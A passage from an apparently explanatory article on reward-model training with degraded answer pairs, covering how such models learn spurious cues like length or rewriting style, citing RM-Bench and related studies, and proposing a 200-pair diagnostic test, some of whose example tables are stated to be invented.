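Degraded pairs raise the penalty for rewritten text, while upgraded pairs, in which the rewrite wins, lower it. With equal numbers of both kinds, the two effects roughly cancel. Crome starts with equal numbers, but its filters may remove more of one kind than the other. Suppose three degraded pairs remain for each upgraded one, and the better answer in every pair scores 3 points higher on quality. The effects then balance when the penalty is about 0.58 points.

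Using equal numbers of damaged and improved answers is not enough if the rewriting model writes them in different styles. It might be vague when removing accuracy and precise when adding it. A more direct remedy is to have the model paraphrase the original answer too, without changing its content, and use the paraphrase in the pair instead of the original. Both answers then have traces of the same model's style, though someone has to check that the paraphrase hasn't lost any content.

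Faithful paraphrases can also be used to test whether a reward model penalises rewritten text. If it doesn't, originals should outscore their paraphrases about half the time. The paraphrases may really be slightly worse, so a reward model trained without degraded pairs should score the same texts for comparison. If the penalty appears only with paraphrases from the model that wrote the training pairs, the reward model has learned to recognise that model's writing.

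### Learning the side effects of an edit

When rewrites that drop a step are also shorter, a reward model can learn that shorter answers are worse. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that data edited to weaken misleading cues in text classification can strengthen one instead.

Joshi and He studied natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had edited sentences so that the correct answer changed. In the original data, pairs containing words like "not" were usually contradictions, and the edits made this association stronger. Joshi and He then tested models on pairs that contained such a word but weren't contradictions. Models trained on ordinary examples got 57.5% of one test set right, and models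 trained with the edited examples got 49.6%. On a second set, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Before training a reward model, a developer can check whether surface features reveal which answer in each pair was degraded. This involves training a simple classifier to pick out the degraded answer using only features such as word counts, headings and hedging phrases. If its accuracy on new pairs is near 50%, those features reveal little. After training, the reward model should be about equally accurate whether the worse answer is the shorter or the longer one.

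If the worse answer is usually shorter or usually longer, pairs can be chosen so that it is longer about as often as it is shorter. This balance has to hold within each attribute. In Crome's global-warming example, the words added by a wordy rewrite offset those lost in an incomplete one, but a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of damage could still learn that a shorter answer is less complete.

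### Noticing only glaring errors

Crome requires the degraded answers to be much lower in quality, so a reward model can rank many of the pairs correctly by recognising blank table cells and absurd claims, without learning to detect errors as small as one wrong word.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example of an error that reward models miss. Three answers explain Schrödinger's cat, and the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores them as follows:

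| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence, with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the same error, plus a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The error costs 0.01 points and the closing phrase gains 0.19, so the longest wrong answer wins.

Plotting the score gap against the severity of the damage shows whether a reward model has this weakness. Take an answer that makes eight factual claims, and write versions in which one, two, four or all eight are false. Two reward models might give these gaps between the original and each version (the numbers are invented):

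| False claims | Gap, first model | Gap, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The second model would look slightly better if the test contained only the version with eight errors, but it can't distinguish between the two answers when the degraded one has only one error.

The number of errors is a crude measure of severity. One wrong dose in a medical answer can do more harm than five wrong dates in a history answer, even though it changes less of the text, so it makes sense to record how much text changed separately from how much the change matters to the user. If the score gap between the original and degraded answers depends only on how much text changed, the reward model has learned to detect editing instead of quality.

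The remedy is to train on answers with different amounts of damage, including pairs that compare a mildly damaged answer with a badly damaged one. Both answers in these pairs are rewrites, so the model is also less likely to learn to penalise rewritten text. Labels for mildly damaged answers need more careful checking, because a small change is more likely to leave an answer as good as before.

### Qualities the pairs leave out

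Joshi and He were mainly concerned with features that nobody edits. In one of their examples, a picture shows a woman with her two children, who are eating pizza. A worker makes a true sentence about it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The worker could also have changed "two" to "three", but a model trained only on the first kind of edit learns to rely on verbs and may ignore numbers.

In a simple linear model, each example has quality features, which always predict the label, and style features, which predict it only in the training data. An edit reverses the label and some of the quality features, and leaves everything else unchanged. The unedited quality features then appear once with each label, so they don't help predict it. The fitted model gives them no weight, just as it gives none to the style features.

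Let m be the share of the quality signal carried by the edited features. If quality and style are equally strong in the training data, the average squared difference from an ideal model's predictions is

- without edited examples: 1/6
- with edited examples: (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

The model does equally well with and without the edits at m = 1/2, when they cover half of the quality signal. If they cover less, adding them makes the model worse. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but their stated assumptions give 0.5.

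Their experiments used the language model RoBERTa and 1,400 training examples. In the edited sets, half of the examples were originals and half were edits of a single type. The table shows accuracy on edits of four types:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
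| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on each kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind and lowered it on the other three. But in a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage, training with replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%.

Varying the types of edit helped more than adding examples. Adding more types raised accuracy on sentences from a different dataset when the total was held at 1,400 examples. Adding more edited examples of the same types helped only up to about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data did better. An earlier study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), also found that edited examples had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

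The mechanism is weaker in a reward model. A quality that the rewriting leaves undamaged cancels in the score gap, just as length does, so degraded pairs don't push its weight to zero. But they can slow the weight's growth, as they did for length in the three-round example. The arithmetic would be the same if the second feature were completeness, so a rewriting model that damaged only correctness would leave the reward model less sensitive to completeness than ordinary training does.

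The direct test is to leave one quality out of the training pairs, then measure accuracy on pairs where one answer is worse in that quality. Srivastava and colleagues varied the ties and the rewriting model but didn't run this test. Crome's low score on following exact instructions fits the argument, but it got only about three fewer items right than the plain model, out of 160.

Choosing attributes separately for each prompt should reduce the problem, because it spreads the damage over many qualities. A search for wrongly scored answers, like the one by Pathmanathan and Huang, could reveal which qualities are still missing, since it doesn't start from a list of them. A developer could read the answers it finds, name the quality the reward model overlooked, and write new degraded pairs for it.

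### Whether the question affects the score

Since degraded answers often contradict themselves, a reward model can rank many pairs correctly by checking whether each answer is internally consistent, without comparing it with the question.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four mathematics reward models for this behaviour. They used each model to choose the best of several solutions. They then repeated the selection after removing the question from the reward model's input, and again after replacing it with a different question. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the Llama models from eight.

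| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and that the question matters little. The Skywork results support this, but selection added so little there that removing the question could hardly have done much harm. With the Llama models, selection added 10.4 and 8.2 points when the question was present. Removing the question reduced those gains by 3.0 and 1.9 points, or roughly a quarter.

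Part of the result also has an innocent explanation. All the candidate solutions were attempts at the same problem, and a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so a reward model can often infer the question from the answer. The drop with a different question shows that the models do compare question and answer when given both. These models learned from solutions marked right or wrong, so the result may not apply to reward models trained on preference pairs.

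For degraded pairs, the same experiment is most useful when the rewrite makes the answer less relevant. If the original answers the question and the rewrite answers a slightly different one, the score gap should be large with the question and close to zero without it. If the gap stays the same, the reward model is responding to something else in the rewrite. The experiment works less well for false facts, because "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is wrong whatever the user asked. A better test for false facts is a wrong answer whose claims all agree with one another. Crome's weak Chat-Hard score without irrelevant-query ties is another reason to check whether the question affects the reward model's scores.

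### Separating content from style with RM-Bench

RM-Bench measures sensitivity to content and to style on the same answers. It has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For general knowledge, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted factual errors into it, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers and picked one correct and one incorrect.

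GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the three Normal ones, the styles match, and in the three Hard ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

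Normal accuracy therefore shows how well a reward model judges content when style gives no help. The difference between Easy and Hard shows how much style affects its choices. A rough model puts both on one scale:

Easy = σ(c + s), Normal = σ(c), Hard = σ(c − s)

Here c is the advantage of better content and s is the advantage of a more elaborate style. Solving for c and s gives the last two columns of this table:

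| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B, plain | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 1.93 | 0.62 |
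| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.44 | 0.52 |

The top row shows the best of the nearly 40 reward models in the original paper. That model averaged 70.1%, and its Hard accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Later models score much higher. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists an average of 85.0% for BR-RM-Qwen-8B, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 96.0% for a model trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

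The two Gemma rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which estimated how each training pair affected the Easy, Normal and Hard results, then reweighted the pairs to lower Easy accuracy and raise Hard accuracy. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but Normal accuracy fell by 1.5. The model became much less biased towards elaborate answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *DynaCF* improved both Hard and Normal accuracy, by smaller amounts.

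The Skywork model in the last row has a slightly larger style effect than the reweighted Gemma model, yet it gets 93.5% of the Hard comparisons right, compared with 56.6% for Gemma. Skywork's sensitivity to content outweighs its remaining style bias. Degraded pairs should increase sensitivity to content, so Normal accuracy is the main measure to track.

Wang and colleagues' results also show that a quality outside the target can get worse. Their reweighted model did much worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. They traced this to a small class of training pairs. A second version, with separate targets for each subject, raised average RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. But it lowered the score by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which they had not used to set the targets.

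RM-Bench has a weakness as a test of models trained on degraded pairs. In its general-knowledge part, the wrong answer is always the edited one, so a model could score better by marking down edited text. The wrong answers there are also about 16% longer in both detailed styles, which would help a model that gives shorter answers higher scores. The mathematics and code parts are less prone to these problems, because GPT-4o wrote both answers from scratch and their lengths are similar.

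A reward model's high accuracy on such tests doesn't guarantee that it will train a good chatbot. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of chatbots trained with the reward models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models. *R-Align* (2026) describes two language-model judges with similar accuracy on three other benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in training with both judges, but one chatbot's performance collapsed.

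### A test with 200 degraded pairs

A developer can test for all four wrong lessons with a fairly small set of new pairs. The prompts should not appear in the training data, and a different language model should write the degraded answers. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) gives a reason to use a different model. In its sentiment experiments, models trained on human-written edits did best on tests made of human-written edits, possibly because the two sets were similar.

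Suppose the 200 pairs cover four qualities, with 25 mild and 25 severe cases of each. Three of the qualities also appear in the training pairs, and the fourth, following exact instructions, doesn't. Within each quality, the worse answer is shorter in half of the pairs and longer in the other half. People check every label. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Damaged quality | Mild, correct out of 25 | Severe, correct out of 25 | Accuracy |
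|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 15 | 24 | 78% |
| Completeness | 19 | 25 | 88% |
| Relevance | 18 | 24 | 84% |
| Exact instructions | 13 | 15 | 56% |
| All | 65 | 88 | 76.5% |

The individual rows suggest two problems despite the respectable overall figure of 76.5%. On exact instructions, the reward model performs close to chance even when the damage is severe, which suggests that it gives little weight to a quality missing from its training pairs. On correctness, it catches 24 of 25 severe errors but only 15 of 25 mild ones, so it may have learned to detect only obvious mistakes.

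The plain reward model should be scored on the same test. If it gets 28 of the 50 exact-instruction pairs right, the degraded pairs failed to teach that quality. If it gets 40, training on the degraded pairs probably made the reward model worse at judging it.

Detecting the other two lessons requires different comparisons. Suppose the reward model is right in 84 of the 100 pairs in which the worse answer is shorter, but in only 69 of the 100 in which it is longer. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the model has probably learned to prefer longer answers. To check whether it penalises rewritten text, the developer needs a second set of 200 pairs, matched for quality and severity but written by the rewriting model that made the training data. If accuracy is much higher on that set in every row, the reward model is probably recognising that rewriting model's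 text. Testing the reward model on faithful paraphrases from both writers would confirm this.

| Wrong lesson | Pattern in the results |
|---|---|
| Rewritten text is worse | Accuracy drops in every row when the rewriting model changes, and originals usually beat faithful paraphrases |
| Shorter text is worse | Accuracy is higher when the worse answer is shorter |
| Only glaring errors count | Accuracy is near 50% for mild damage and near 100% for severe damage |
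| Some qualities don't count | One quality stays near 50% at both severities |

With 25 pairs in a cell, only large differences in accuracy are reliable. A score of 15 out of 25 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 39% to 79%, so the weak result on mild errors of correctness could be due to chance. Writing another 100 mild correctness pairs would narrow that range to about 9 points either side, and would take far less work than training a new reward model to fix a problem that may not exist.
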